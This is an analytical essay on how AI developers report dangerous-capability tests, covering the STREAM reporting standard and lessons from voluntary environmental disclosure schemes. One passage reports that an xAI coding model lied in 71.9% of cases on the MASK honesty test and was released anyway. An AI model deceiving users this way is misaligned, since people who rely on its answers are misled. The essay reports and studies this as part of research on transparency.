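Comparisons with experts have the same problem. The human experts averaged about 22% on the harder version, so comparing that figure with a model's score on the easier one exaggerates the model's lead. Google avoided this mistake by leaving out the human score, but readers then couldn't tell that Gemini 2.5 Pro had matched or beaten experts on most of the biology tests. Of the three companies Reed and colleagues studied, only Google published confidence intervals for its virology scores.

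Outside checks are the hardest item to compare because their independence varies so much. A firm that only supplies a test, for example, may not have seen how the developer ran it.

Missing details are common well beyond biology. The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, runs a database of published test results. Its paper *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results lack at least one setup detail needed to repeat the test. Developers most often leave out the maximum length of the model's answers and the settings used to generate them.

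### STREAM, a standard for biology and chemistry reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that would prevent much of this confusion. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It covers tests of chemical and biological ability that consist of set questions or tasks, but not experiments that measure how much a model helps people or exercises in which experts try to provoke dangerous answers.

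STREAM has 28 items in six groups:

- what threat the test concerns, which scores would cause concern, and an example question
- how many questions the test has, what form they take and how people or software grade them
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how testers drew out its abilities
- the scores, how uncertain they are and how they change under other conditions
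- how human experts performed, or another comparison and the reason for using it
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and any disagreements

Each item gives half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller one. A developer that tested its model on 48 questions can meet the item on test size by stating that number. If it used only part of a longer test, it must also state the original length and how it chose the questions. The information has to appear in the report, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that readers would have to find in another paper.

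Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the three reports described above, all published before STREAM. OpenAI's best-documented biology test met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met five of 19. Combining the best example of each item from the three reports would satisfy 16 of 23 items at least partly, including eight in full, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's reporting practices.

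None of the three reports met the other seven items. No company provided an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led it to a different conclusion. Scoring required judgment, and all three analysts had helped to write STREAM, but they settled disagreements together and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also thought reports had become more detailed over time.

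Complying with STREAM would take some work. Up to 23 of its 28 items could apply to each test, and the other five apply once to the whole report. If about 20 items apply to each test, a report with six biology tests needs roughly 125 answers. McCaslin and colleagues found that many answers take only a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. Developers already know most of the answers, such as the number of questions in a test, and can reuse descriptions of a test in later reports.

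That count leaves out the risk of helping competitors or attackers. STREAM lets a company omit hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them. This protects the details but requires an institute with the time and expertise to check them before release. In the threshold model, STREAM adds a small burden in staff time and could add a larger one by exposing trade secrets.

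STREAM also measures only how well a company reports its tests. A developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a poor test, or tests of a dangerous model. The reporting needed for a high score makes such problems easier for outsiders to notice, so some companies may not want to score well.

### Do critics punish the most open companies?

A company that publishes 200 pages gives critics more to attack than one that publishes six, so harsh reviews could lead developers to write less. Reed and colleagues, for example, chose three of the most detailed reports available because some other companies had published nothing on their leading models, or too little about biology to score. Their study publicly listed omissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not by less open companies.

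Publishing precise promises can also expose a company to criticism. In August 2025, xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Critics could identify the conflict only because xAI had published both a limit and a score, so a framework without a number would have protected it from this criticism.

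OpenAI had a similar experience in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet its framework's standard. Critics seized on the admission. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, but two of the critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, disagreed.

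But publishing little did not protect prominent companies from scrutiny. Google's late, short card led to the lawmakers' letter, and xAI's missing card made headlines. Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers mostly test well-known American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular. Publishing nothing may therefore help an obscure company avoid the scrutiny that a famous one will attract whatever it publishes.

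Graders have also tended to reward openness. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic received the highest grade for sharing information (B+) and the highest grade overall, though the reviewers criticized it for dropping its promise to pause and for its military work. DeepSeek and Mistral, which received a D− for sharing information, failed overall. A reviewer may find more faults in a longer report, but a ranking that also includes companies with short reports or none can show how serious those faults are by comparison.

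The companies in these disputes kept publishing reports. According to Gallagher, xAI reported a MASK score of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, just under its own limit. xAI then published cards for later models, and OpenAI has published long reports on its models since GPT-5.3-Codex. This is evidence against the claim that criticism makes developers stop publishing reports, but it comes from a few prominent companies. They could also have become more careful about which numbers and admissions they include. Tracking individual items from one card to the next would show whether those that attract criticism are dropped more often than the rest.

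A company's promises about how it will respond to a bad result may matter more than criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that its promise to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If he is right about the pressure, it could affect a report's conclusions without making the report later or shorter. Such a bias would be easier to detect if developers met STREAM's requirement to state in advance which results would change their minds. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored met it.

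## What happened when US environmental programs demanded more of volunteers?

In 2006, the US government tightened the rules of its voluntary greenhouse gas registry, and most of the organizations that had been reporting to it did not return. The registry received reports from 221 organizations for 2005, but from only 30 when it reopened under the new rules in late 2009. The registry comes closer to a before-and-after test than the AI transparency index does, because one agency ran it throughout and any organization could take part. But it had accepted no reports for three years and rival schemes had appeared, so the stricter rules probably explain only part of the fall.

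Voluntary programs at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had fewer members when entry was stricter. But some of the programs that were easier to join achieved very little, so a large membership was not always worth having.

### The registry under easy rules

Congress created the registry in section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Organizations used it to record their greenhouse gas emissions and their steps to cut them. One reason to take part was that a future climate policy might credit companies for reductions they could document.

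The first rules, from 1994, left most choices to the reporter. The Department of Energy (2006) later said it had made them "intentionally flexible" to attract as many participants as possible. A company could choose which gases to include and whether to report its total emissions or a single project. It could also measure a reduction against either an earlier year or an estimate of what would otherwise have happened (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007, *Evaluating Voluntary Programs in the United States*).

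Suppose a power company makes an old plant more efficient, which saves 5 units of emissions, and opens a new plant that adds 15. Its emissions have risen by 10. Under the 1994 rules, it could report the saving of 5 and leave out the new plant.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistical agency, ran the registry. The registry's newsletter, *The Greenhouse Gas Volunteer* (2007), lists 108 participants for 1994, 236 for 2000 and 221 for 2005. The 2005 figure was 5% lower than the 2004 figure, partly because EIA was closing the old scheme and could not accept late reports.

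Almost half of the 425 organizations that ever reported were already absent in 2005, before the rules changed. Some of the remaining reporters were also becoming more thorough. The share giving figures for their whole organization rose from 36% for 1994 to 53% for 2005, and the share using a simplified short form fell from 32% to 15%.

### What the new rules required

In 2002, President George W. Bush ordered that the registry's data be made more accurate and easier to verify. The Department of Energy spent four years on new rules, holding workshops and collecting hundreds of comments. The rules took effect in June 2006, and the department corrected the technical part in 2007.

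The new rules moved the registry's focus from individual projects to whole organizations. Before a company could report any reduction, it had to choose a base period and submit an inventory of its emissions for that period. It also had to use prescribed methods, which the department graded from A to D. The agency abolished the short form.

The department kept an easier option for companies that did not want official recognition of their reductions. To "register" reductions, a company had to meet the full requirements. If it emitted more than 10,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide or its equivalent a year, it had to inventory its whole organization, and its methods had to average at least a B. It could then hold the registered reductions in case a later law gave them value. A company that only wanted to "report" reductions could cover part of its organization and use weaker methods. Some commenters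 wanted equal recognition for both, but the department refused because large emitters would then have had less reason to do the more costly work.

EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Survey* (2007), a submission to the White House budget office, raised the estimated time for each report from 40 hours to 60 hours, or about $4,600 at the assumed hourly rate. An association of rural electric cooperatives cited a much higher estimate, that a utility would spend $50,000 to $100,000 on consultants in the first year, plus 40 to 100 hours of staff time. Southern Company, a large utility, had already spent more than 100 hours starting to learn the requirements. BP warned that the complexity might discourage current and new reporters.

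These companies had an interest in arguing for a less demanding form, but the agency also expected participation to fall from 235 reporters, the figure in its previous submission, to 150.

### Did only the careless reporters leave?

The registry reopened in November 2009 and accepted reports until May 2010. By July 2010, 52 organizations had enrolled and 34 had filed, according to EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Survey* (2010). Neither BP nor Southern Company had enrolled. EIA's final summary, *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2009* (2011), lists 30 reporters, whose direct emissions equaled about 3% of the US total.

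The number of organizations reporting on all their operations fell under the new rules. This suggests that the rules did not just drive out companies that had been reporting a few flattering projects while keeping the serious ones.

| Coverage of the report | Data for 2005 | 2009–10 cycle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organization | 118 | 22 | −81% |
| Only part of it | 103 | 9 | −91% |
| All reports | 221 | 31 | −86% |

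The number of partial reporters fell slightly faster than the number of whole-organization reporters, as the explanation predicts, and the share of reports covering the whole organization rose from 53% to 71%. But about half of the total decline came from participants that already reported on the whole organization.

The two counts are not quite comparable. For 2005, the agency counted any organization that reported emissions or reductions for all its operations, however roughly it calculated them. In 2009–10, it counted full inventories. Some of the 118 may therefore have been unable to meet the new standard. Some of the later 22 may also be newcomers, in which case even fewer of the original group returned. Still, for the new rules to have removed only careless reporters, most of the 118 would have to have been careless.

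The easier option did not prevent the fall either. It probably kept some organizations in the registry, since 19 of the 31 reports used it, but they still had to choose a base period and follow prescribed methods. The Edison Electric Institute, the electric utilities' trade association, had asked the agency to redesign the short form for organizations that did not want to register reductions. The agency refused because running a second form would take more resources without improving the data much. The loss of the short form can't explain the fall on its own, though, since only about 33 organizations had used it for 2005.

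The remaining 31 reports were good by the registry's own standard. In 30 of them, the organization's methods averaged at least a B, or the organization certified that it had used only A- and B-rated methods. Independent verification was optional, and only one report, from the pipeline company El Paso, had it.

### Three years without reports

No organization could report between the end of the 2006 cycle and November 2009. EIA had planned to collect reports for 2006, 2007 and 2008 together in 2009, according to its *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program*, but it accepted only inventories for organizations' base periods. A company that wanted recognition for cutting emissions had to do the preparatory work first and report the reduction in a later cycle. Some companies may also have lost the staff who knew how to prepare a report, or the habit of preparing one.

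Meanwhile, Congress passed a law in December 2007 that led the EPA to require yearly emissions reports starting in 2011. The rule covered facilities emitting at least 25,000 metric tons a year, as well as suppliers of fossil fuels. Electric utilities had dominated the voluntary registry, and many of their plants emit that much. The EPA's rule may have made a voluntary report seem redundant, although preparing for it could also have made a voluntary report easier to produce. EIA argued that the programs were not duplicates, because the EPA's covered only emissions from individual facilities, while the registry covered whole organizations and their reductions.

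Companies could also report elsewhere. *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Disclosure* (2008), a law review article, lists registries in California and the eastern states among the programs that developed without a federal climate law. Of the 30 organizations that reported in 2009–10, 23 also took part in other voluntary programs, including ten in the EPA's Climate Leaders. Taking part in both programs created extra work for the utility Exelon. An outside firm had verified its emissions inventory for Climate Leaders, but the registry had slightly different requirements and could not count Exelon's report as verified. AI developers could face the same problem if several schemes ask for outside testing on different terms.

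The new online form was also slow and had software bugs, as the agency acknowledged in a notice posted with EIA's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Suspended* (2011). These problems may have discouraged some of the organizations that enrolled but did not file. They do little to explain the rest of the decline, because more than 160 of the 221 organizations that reported for 2005 had not enrolled.

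The agency's 2007 forecast gives a rough way to separate the causes. When officials made it, they knew the registry's new rules, but Congress had not yet acted on compulsory reporting, and they still expected to reopen the registry that autumn. They predicted a loss of 85 reporters, and the actual loss from the same starting point was about 205. If they judged the effect of the rules correctly, the rules caused about two-fifths of the loss, and the delay, the EPA's rule and other changes caused the rest. But companies had told officials that their estimate of the burden was too low, and if so, the rules caused more of the loss.

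The agency opened a second cycle in April 2011, expecting 100 reporters, but suspended the program the following month, citing budget cuts. A completed second cycle might have shown whether participation would recover.

### Three EPA programs with different entry requirements

The EPA's programs allow a different kind of comparison, between schemes with easy and strict rules run by the same agency. Coglianese and Nash examined three of the most prominent, all of which rewarded companies for doing more than the law required.

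| | 33/50 | Performance Track | Project XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1991 | 2000 | 1995 |
| How to join | A letter, for which the EPA supplied a one-paragraph sample | A 22-page application and a check of the applicant's legal record | A negotiated agreement with the EPA, state officials and community groups |
| Checks on members | None | A 12-page public report each year, and EPA visits to about 10% of sites | Terms set for each project |
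| Main reward | A certificate | Recognition, fewer routine inspections and lighter paperwork | Exemptions from specific environmental rules |
| Members | About 1,300 | 548 in October 2008 | 50 agreements by December 2000 |

The EPA named its 33/50 program after its goals of cutting national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. A company could join by promising to reduce its releases of one of these chemicals by any amount. The EPA sent the same certificate to every company that joined, although it could not quantify the promises in up to 40% of the companies' letters. It invited about 8,000 companies, starting with the largest polluters, and followed up by telephone, but only about one in six joined. Many companies may see no reason to join a voluntary program even when it requires almost nothing of them.

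Performance Track was the most similar to a demanding AI reporting scheme, because members had to publish a report every year and have an outsider assess their environmental management system. They also had to make four commitments for the next three years, then reapply. Nearly 5,600 US facilities already had a suitable management system because they were certified under ISO 14001. EPA staff routinely contacted these facilities, but the program's total membership was about a tenth of that number.

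The rewards were modest. The EPA estimated that its first set of exemptions would save the average member about $1,350 a year. One exemption let members store hazardous waste on site for longer, but some managers told Coglianese and Nash that this would raise the risk of spills and of lawsuits over them. About half of the members had no major environmental permit, so relief from regulation was probably worth little to them.

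Project XL offered much larger rewards. Its agreement with Intel, for example, spared a semiconductor plant 30 to 50 permit reviews a year and probably saved the company millions of dollars. But an independent study of 11 early projects found that companies spent about $350,000 on each proposal, half of it on dealing with the EPA. Final agreements took an average of 26 months. President Bill Clinton had promised 50 agreements in the first year, but the EPA took five years to reach that number. It closed the program two years later, after signing only a handful more.

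The most complex and innovative proposals, which the program existed to encourage, cost the most to negotiate. Because most of the burden came from negotiation, the program's difficulties provide little evidence about reporting requirements. They do suggest that a company may give up on a valuable reward if it has to satisfy several outside groups first. An AI scheme in which a regulator, outside testers and advocacy groups all had to approve a developer's report could create a similar burden.

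### Why the best rewards attracted the fewest members

Surprisingly, membership fell as rewards rose. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the risks an agency takes when it rewards companies it regulates. If the EPA gives a company public praise and an exemption, and the company then has a serious accident, critics can accuse the agency of favoring industry. The agency can't observe everything a company does, so it protects itself with longer applications, inspections and the right to expel members. It needs more of this protection when the reward is larger.

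Performance Track's history fits the explanation. When the EPA proposed more exemptions for members, environmental groups objected that the entry requirements did not guarantee superior performance. In 2007, the EPA's inspector general found that, despite these requirements, some members had worse records on legal compliance or toxic releases than their industry's average. The agency had already scaled back its original plans for regulatory relief, so members had to meet strict requirements for a smaller reward.

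To see whether the pattern was general, Coglianese and Nash rated 29 EPA programs on two three-point scales, one for how strict their entry requirements were and one for how much they offered members. All three programs with the strictest entry requirements offered high benefits, while none of the six with the easiest did. Average membership was lower in the strict programs.

The averages are weak evidence because the programs recruited from very different groups. SunWise, which teaches children about the dangers of the sun, had about 13,000 member schools. Sustainable Futures, which offered chemical companies faster regulatory treatment, had three qualifying businesses after almost three years. Coglianese and Nash did not adjust for how many organizations could have joined each program, how hard the EPA promoted it or whether companies feared regulation.

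A closer comparison comes from an indoor air quality program in which school districts could seek either an award with easy entry requirements or one with stricter requirements. The awards offered similar benefits, and the easier one had 54 members while the stricter one had 44. This comparison removes most of the differences between the programs. But a gap of ten members is small, and districts may have valued the stricter award more because it recognized them as leaders.

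The evidence is more convincing because strict programs usually offered larger rewards, which should have attracted more members. If they had fewer members anyway, either the burden had a strong effect or companies placed little value on the rewards. Coglianese and Nash think both were true. They predicted that government programs would keep attracting few members unless they asked for almost nothing, because agencies that raised the rewards would have to raise the requirements too.

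Daniel Fiorino, who also studies these programs, was more hopeful. He called them "a path for systemic change" and saw Performance Track as an example of regulation in which government and business share responsibility for the environment. The program's growth partly supports his view. Membership rose from 227 facilities in the first round of applications to 548 in 2008, or about 12% a year, and the EPA did not abandon its demanding requirements.

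But at that rate, the program would have needed about 20 more years to match the number of US facilities that already held ISO 14001 certificates. The EPA has since closed the program, so nobody can know whether the growth would have continued. Fiorino's argument also depends partly on members influencing other companies, which a member count does not measure. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) judged any such effects on companies outside the programs to be weak at best.

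Governments that offer AI developers lighter regulation in return for voluntary reports could face the same political pressure the EPA faced. A serious safety failure at a developer would embarrass the officials who had exempted it. The EU Code carries less of this risk because it does not exempt signatories from any of their legal duties.

### What did the easy programs achieve?

Releases of the 33/50 program's 17 chemicals fell by about 55% between 1988 and 1995, but the program did not cause all of that reduction. The EPA measured from 1988, and more than a quarter of the reduction came before the program began in 1991. About a fifth of the total reduction came from one industrial solvent, whose releases fell because of a ban under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Some of the solvent's decline may also have come before 1991.

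Between 1991 and 1994, members cut their releases of the target chemicals by 49%, while other companies cut theirs by 30%. This doesn't show that the program caused the difference. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, explains that firms with more opportunities to cut emissions are more likely to join, so a direct comparison can mislead.

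Coglianese and Nash summarize studies that tried to correct for such differences and reached conflicting results. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry and found that the program was associated with a 28% decline in releases of the target chemicals from 1991 to 1993. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two chemicals that the Montreal Protocol required companies to phase out, and found that the program did not reduce emissions of the other 15 in most industries and that those emissions rose in the chemical industry.

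Gamper-Rabindran found reductions only in the paper and fabricated metals industries. In fabricated metals, companies achieved them by sending chemicals to off-site recyclers, although the program's preferred method was to produce less waste. Her result weakens the claim that 33/50 worked, because companies would have had to phase out the two excluded chemicals anyway. But a third study, by Abdoul Sam and Robert Innes, also linked the program to lower releases, so it is unclear whether the program had any effect.

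The greenhouse gas registry's early reports were misleading in a more direct way. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions participants reported with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions, but their emissions rose, while those of nonparticipants fell. Joining had no significant effect on changes in a firm's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output). Participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, with good reason to appear responsible.

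Readers may have been better off without many of the reports that disappeared when the number of reporters fell from 221 to 30, because a list of successful projects gave a false picture of a company whose emissions were growing. Under its old rules, the registry had broad participation but also extensive selective reporting. An AI scheme could similarly attract every developer by letting each choose which safety tests to publish, but the reports would probably make the developers' models look safer than they were.

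The stricter rules would have reduced this problem without ending it. A large emitter that wanted to register reductions had to disclose emissions from its whole organization, so readers could see whether they were rising. But the rules measured reductions mainly by emissions intensity, or emissions per unit of output. If a company's output grows from 100 units to 130 and its emissions grow from 100 to 110, its intensity falls by about 15%, so it could claim a reduction while emitting more.

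The strict programs' achievements are also uncertain. The EPA reported that Performance Track members cut hazardous waste by about 52,000 tons between 2000 and 2006, but nobody had established how much they would have cut anyway. For Project XL, the agency added up the benefits companies had predicted in their proposals. In a 2016 review of research on voluntary programs in several countries, Coglianese and Nash found mostly small effects and concluded that programs work best when government checks members' claims and can credibly threaten to regulate.

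Researchers could test 33/50 only because a law already required companies to report their toxic releases, whether or not they joined the program. The data had flaws, since companies could lower their figures by changing how they estimated releases, or stop reporting a chemical once they used less than a set amount. But the same reporting rules applied to members and non-members. To tell whether a voluntary AI scheme makes developers safer, researchers would need similar information about the developers that don't join.

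## Do stricter environmental standards and climate pledges lose members?

Two environmental management standards have competed in Europe since the 1990s, and the stricter one has far fewer members. The record of climate pledges is more mixed. The largest climate alliance of banks closed in 2025 after many of its biggest members left, but political pressure explains their departure better than the alliance's rules do. A body that approves companies' climate targets removed more than 200 commitments in 2024, but the number of approved targets kept growing.

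### Two standards, one with a public report

ISO 14001, the audited environmental management standard, doesn't require companies to report their performance publicly. The EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) includes the same management system but also requires members to publish a statement, checked by an independent verifier, covering energy, materials, water, waste, biodiversity and air emissions. Members must also involve their employees and provide evidence that they comply with environmental law. In AI terms, ISO 14001 is like an audit of a developer's safety procedures, and EMAS is like the same audit plus a published system card that an outsider has verified.

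ISO 14001 spread much faster than EMAS. IEMA's *ISO reports global growth in certificated EMSs* (2013) put the worldwide total at 285,844 certificates at the end of 2012, when EMAS had 4,473 registered organizations. Much of that gap exists because EMAS has few members outside Europe. But according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), Italy alone had 28,116 ISO 14001 certificates in 2024, more than six times the current number of EMAS organizations worldwide.

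The ISO totals are less reliable from year to year. They rose to 346,189 in 2016 and 348,218 in 2020, fell to 300,410 in 2023 and jumped to 676,232 in 2024. China accounted for 56% of the 2024 total. Certificates for ISO's workplace safety standard almost tripled in the same year, which suggests that the jump reflects a change in who reported their figures more than a surge in new certificates. ISO (2017), which publishes the standards, warns that its totals fluctuate with the number of certification bodies that take part in its survey.

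### What happened when each standard became stricter

The EU revised EMAS in 2009, with effect from 2010. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1221/2009* (2009) called for a stronger check on members' legal compliance, partly so that governments could trust members enough to relax other rules for them. The EU also hoped to reduce paperwork for small firms, and began letting companies register sites in several countries under one number. The table gives figures from the European Commission's *Fitness Check* (2017) for the years around the change, and the latest count from its *EMAS* (2026) page.

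| Year | EMAS organizations | EMAS sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,084 | 4,116 |
| 2009 | 4,296 | 6,931 |
| 2010 | 4,435 | 7,702 |
| 2012 | 4,473 | 8,177 |
| 2014 (mid-year) | 4,049 | 7,556 |
| 2026 (May) | 4,450 | 20,458 |

The number of organizations grew by 39% in the four years before the change and by 4% in the three years after it. Some of this slowdown is only in the count, because companies could now merge several registrations into one. But the number of sites also grew more slowly, by 18% over those three years compared with 68% over the previous four. The Commission attributes the fall after 2012 mainly to Italy and Spain, where it coincided with the economic crisis. Stricter checks may have contributed to the slowdown, but their effect can't be separated from that of the crisis using these figures.

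When the EU revised the scheme, it calculated that EMAS could reach 23,000 sites within five years if every country did as well as the best three. It had about a third of that number in 2014. The 2026 total is much closer, but the number of organizations is only 15 higher than in 2010, so almost all the growth since then came from organizations registering more sites. Germany had 1,229 organizations in April 2014 and 1,228 in December 2025, while its sites rose from 1,882 to 5,510. *Indicator*, published by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), attributes a sharp increase in 2024 to a single food retailer that registered all its sites. Counting models instead of developers could give a similarly misleading measure of participation in an AI scheme.

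ISO 14001 also became stricter when its 2015 edition adopted some elements of EMAS. The number of certificates grew by 8% that year, according to IEMA's *Latest ISO 14001 data shows global growth* (2016), and by another 8% in 2016. This growth is weak evidence that companies accepted the stricter standard, because they had three years to switch and only 23,167 of the 346,189 certificates in 2016 were for the new edition. The count was almost flat between 2016 and 2020, a period that includes the deadline for switching, but the changes in who reports to ISO make that hard to interpret too.

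ISO published another edition in April 2026, which it says raises expectations of senior managers, suppliers and internal audits but keeps companies' existing systems valid. This spreads the extra work over time, and members never face a single date when they must decide whether to stay.

### Why EMAS stayed small

The European Commission expects stricter EMAS requirements to raise the cost of compliance and so reduce voluntary participation, although companies also join because demanding rules make the scheme credible. An official summary from the European Parliament suggests that EMAS's much stricter requirements may explain part of the difference in numbers.

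Cost alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The Commission describes EMAS as only slightly more expensive to run than ISO 14001, though less flexible. In a survey by its evaluators, 467 registered organizations ranked the lack of market recognition as the main barrier, followed by public authorities giving members too little in return. Companies' customers usually ask for ISO 14001, which the Commission calls the "licence to operate", so a company that already has it gains little from the extra work of EMAS. The survey covered only members, who had already accepted the cost, so it probably understates how much cost deters others.

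In a 2009 study, Vernon and colleagues questioned 25 European organizations that had withdrawn from EMAS. The most important reason for leaving was that the benefits were too small or unclear to justify registration. In telephone interviews, former members in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia most often complained that the public did not care about environmental statements, the published reports that make EMAS most useful to outsiders. They were also disappointed by how little regulatory relief they had received. Almost half of them had an ISO 14001 certificate.

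Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues surveyed 361 Spanish members in 2012, and 11% said they would not renew. The cost of registration did not significantly affect whether members planned to stay. Organizations that had joined with the help of public incentives were less likely to renew, while those that wanted to improve their environmental performance were more likely to. A temporary subsidy can therefore raise membership without giving organizations a lasting reason to stay.

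Lasting legal advantages seem to work better. *Companies' participation in EMAS* (Glachant, Schucht and colleagues, 2002) compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK and found that regulatory relief was the most powerful way to attract companies. Germany exempts EMAS members from compulsory energy audits, but not companies that have only ISO 14001. Catalonia inspects members less often, and France accepts their public statements in place of a compulsory environmental report. In 2014, more than 80% of registered organizations were in Germany, Spain, Italy and Austria, which all had long-term policies to support the scheme.

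The comparison between countries doesn't prove that relief caused the difference. Germany promoted EMAS heavily from the start, and edie's *EMAS II revisions to increase coverage and compatibility* reported that Germany had about 75% of the first 2,000 registrations. Glachant and colleagues doubted that other countries would copy the German approach, because relief depends on each country's regulatory traditions. The scheme's later history supports them, since governments wait for companies to show interest before offering rewards, and companies wait for the rewards before joining.

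Stricter law can also make a voluntary scheme harder to join. *Setting one voluntary standard in a heterogeneous Europe* (Borsky and Blanco, 2014) examines EMAS registrations across EU countries from 1995 to 2011. It compares each country with itself over time and allows for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Registrations fell as environmental regulation became stricter, and the drop was larger in countries with more corruption. The pattern was similar for ISO 14001.

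Borsky and Blanco's explanation is that EMAS members must comply with the law, so each new legal requirement raises the standard for membership. Their study is the closest the research on the two standards comes to a before-and-after test, but it measures strictness by revenue from environmental taxes, an imperfect measure of how demanding the rules are. It also examines changes in the law, not in EMAS's own requirements. For AI, the result implies that a mandatory minimum could reduce membership of a voluntary scheme that builds on it, even if total disclosure rises.

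An earlier study of 320 European sites, which the Commission cites, found better environmental management under EMAS, the smaller and stricter scheme, than under ISO 14001. This was mostly because EMAS members monitored, documented and reported their performance better. But Wagner (2020), in *Global governance in new public environmental management*, found from surveys of manufacturers between 2001 and 2016 that neither standard did much to encourage pollution prevention or greener products beyond what it required.

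The clearest benefit of EMAS is that it gives outsiders information about its members' environmental performance. Evaluators who read a sample of members' statements found that performance had improved on seven of nine measures and worsened on waste and materials. They could not check this for ISO 14001, because its members don't have to publish results. Because EMAS has so few members, though, the Commission judged its total environmental effect to be limited compared with that of compulsory rules.

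### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

EMAS, a strict scheme, never became large, but the Net-Zero Banking Alliance grew quickly and then collapsed. It started in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative, and its members promised to bring the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. New members had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner, and then had to report their progress every year. In 2024, the alliance extended its guidelines to cover emissions linked to the shares and bonds that banks help their clients sell. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

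Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The five other largest US banks had followed by early January 2025, and several of Canada's largest banks left later that month. In April, the alliance loosened its rules, and members no longer had to align their targets with limiting global warming to 1.5°C (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025).

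Banks kept leaving under the looser rules. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. According to UNEP FI (2025), the alliance's steering group called a vote on 27 August on replacing membership with guidance that any bank could use. Members approved the change, and the alliance stopped operating on 3 October.

Departures from the alliance began in the US and then spread to Canada (ESG Dive, 2025). Every member faced the same requirements, so departures should have been spread across countries if the rules had been the main reason for leaving. The departures also began within weeks of the election, about eight months after the alliance had extended its guidelines. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset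 manager, left.

The extended guidelines could still have influenced some banks' decisions to leave. US banks do a lot of business arranging share and bond sales, so the change affected them more than many other members. A bank that was already unsure about the burden would have needed less political pressure to leave. But if the burden had been decisive, relaxing it in April should have kept more of the remaining large banks.

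Departures also encouraged more departures. Barclays said it left because most global banks had already done so. A club's shared reputation loses much of its value when the best-known members go. A scheme for AI developers would be especially vulnerable to this because it would have so few potential members.

The antitrust allegation depended on the banks' agreement to pursue a common goal that could affect which companies received loans. Critics could present that as collusion, but an agreement to answer the same questions in public is much harder to present that way. AI developers that promised to pause together would therefore probably face more legal risk than developers that agreed to publish scores on the same test.

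### Expelling members and failing those that don't answer

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' emissions targets are consistent with international climate goals, did not shrink after it began enforcing its rules more strictly. Companies that commit to setting a target have 24 months to submit one for approval. In March 2024, the initiative publicly marked the commitments of 239 companies as removed because they had missed this deadline. They were almost a quarter of the companies that had joined its campaign for more ambitious targets. Microsoft and Unilever were among them, although both kept shorter-term targets that the initiative had already approved.

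About 4,200 companies had approved targets at the end of 2023, and the number had roughly doubled by mid-2025, so the removals did not deter most companies. The initiative also lost little real participation, since the companies it removed had promised a target and not delivered one. Keeping them would have made the list longer but less informative, like the list of Seoul signatories, which includes companies that never published a safety framework.

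This growth doesn't show that tougher requirements are harmless. The initiative was enforcing a deadline that companies had accepted when they joined, not adding a new requirement. Some companies may also have decided not to commit after seeing others removed, and the total doesn't show how many.

CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental information from companies on behalf of investors and large corporate customers, grades companies instead of expelling them. Companies receive A to D− for their answers, and a company that refuses an investor's request receives an F, which reflects its failure to disclose and not its environmental record. The AI transparency index began to apply similar pressure, though less consistently, when it scored some companies that had declined to report.

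The number of companies answering CDP's questionnaire rose from about 9,600 in 2020 to 13,000 in 2021, 18,700 in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and 24,800 in 2024. Over the same years, CDP made its top grade harder to get, for example by expecting a credible plan for reaching climate goals. Annual growth slowed from 44% in 2022 to 23% in 2023 and 8% in 2024, and the total appears to have fallen to about 22,000 in 2025.

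Tougher grading is not the most likely reason for the slowdown. A company that can't meet the conditions for an A can still answer and get a lower grade, which is usually better than an F. The length of the questionnaire affects every company that answers, and in 2024 CDP merged its separate forms on climate, forests and water into one. The slowdown also overlapped with new European reporting laws and the political reaction against climate policy in the US. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, because many of the companies whose customers or investors cared most had already joined.

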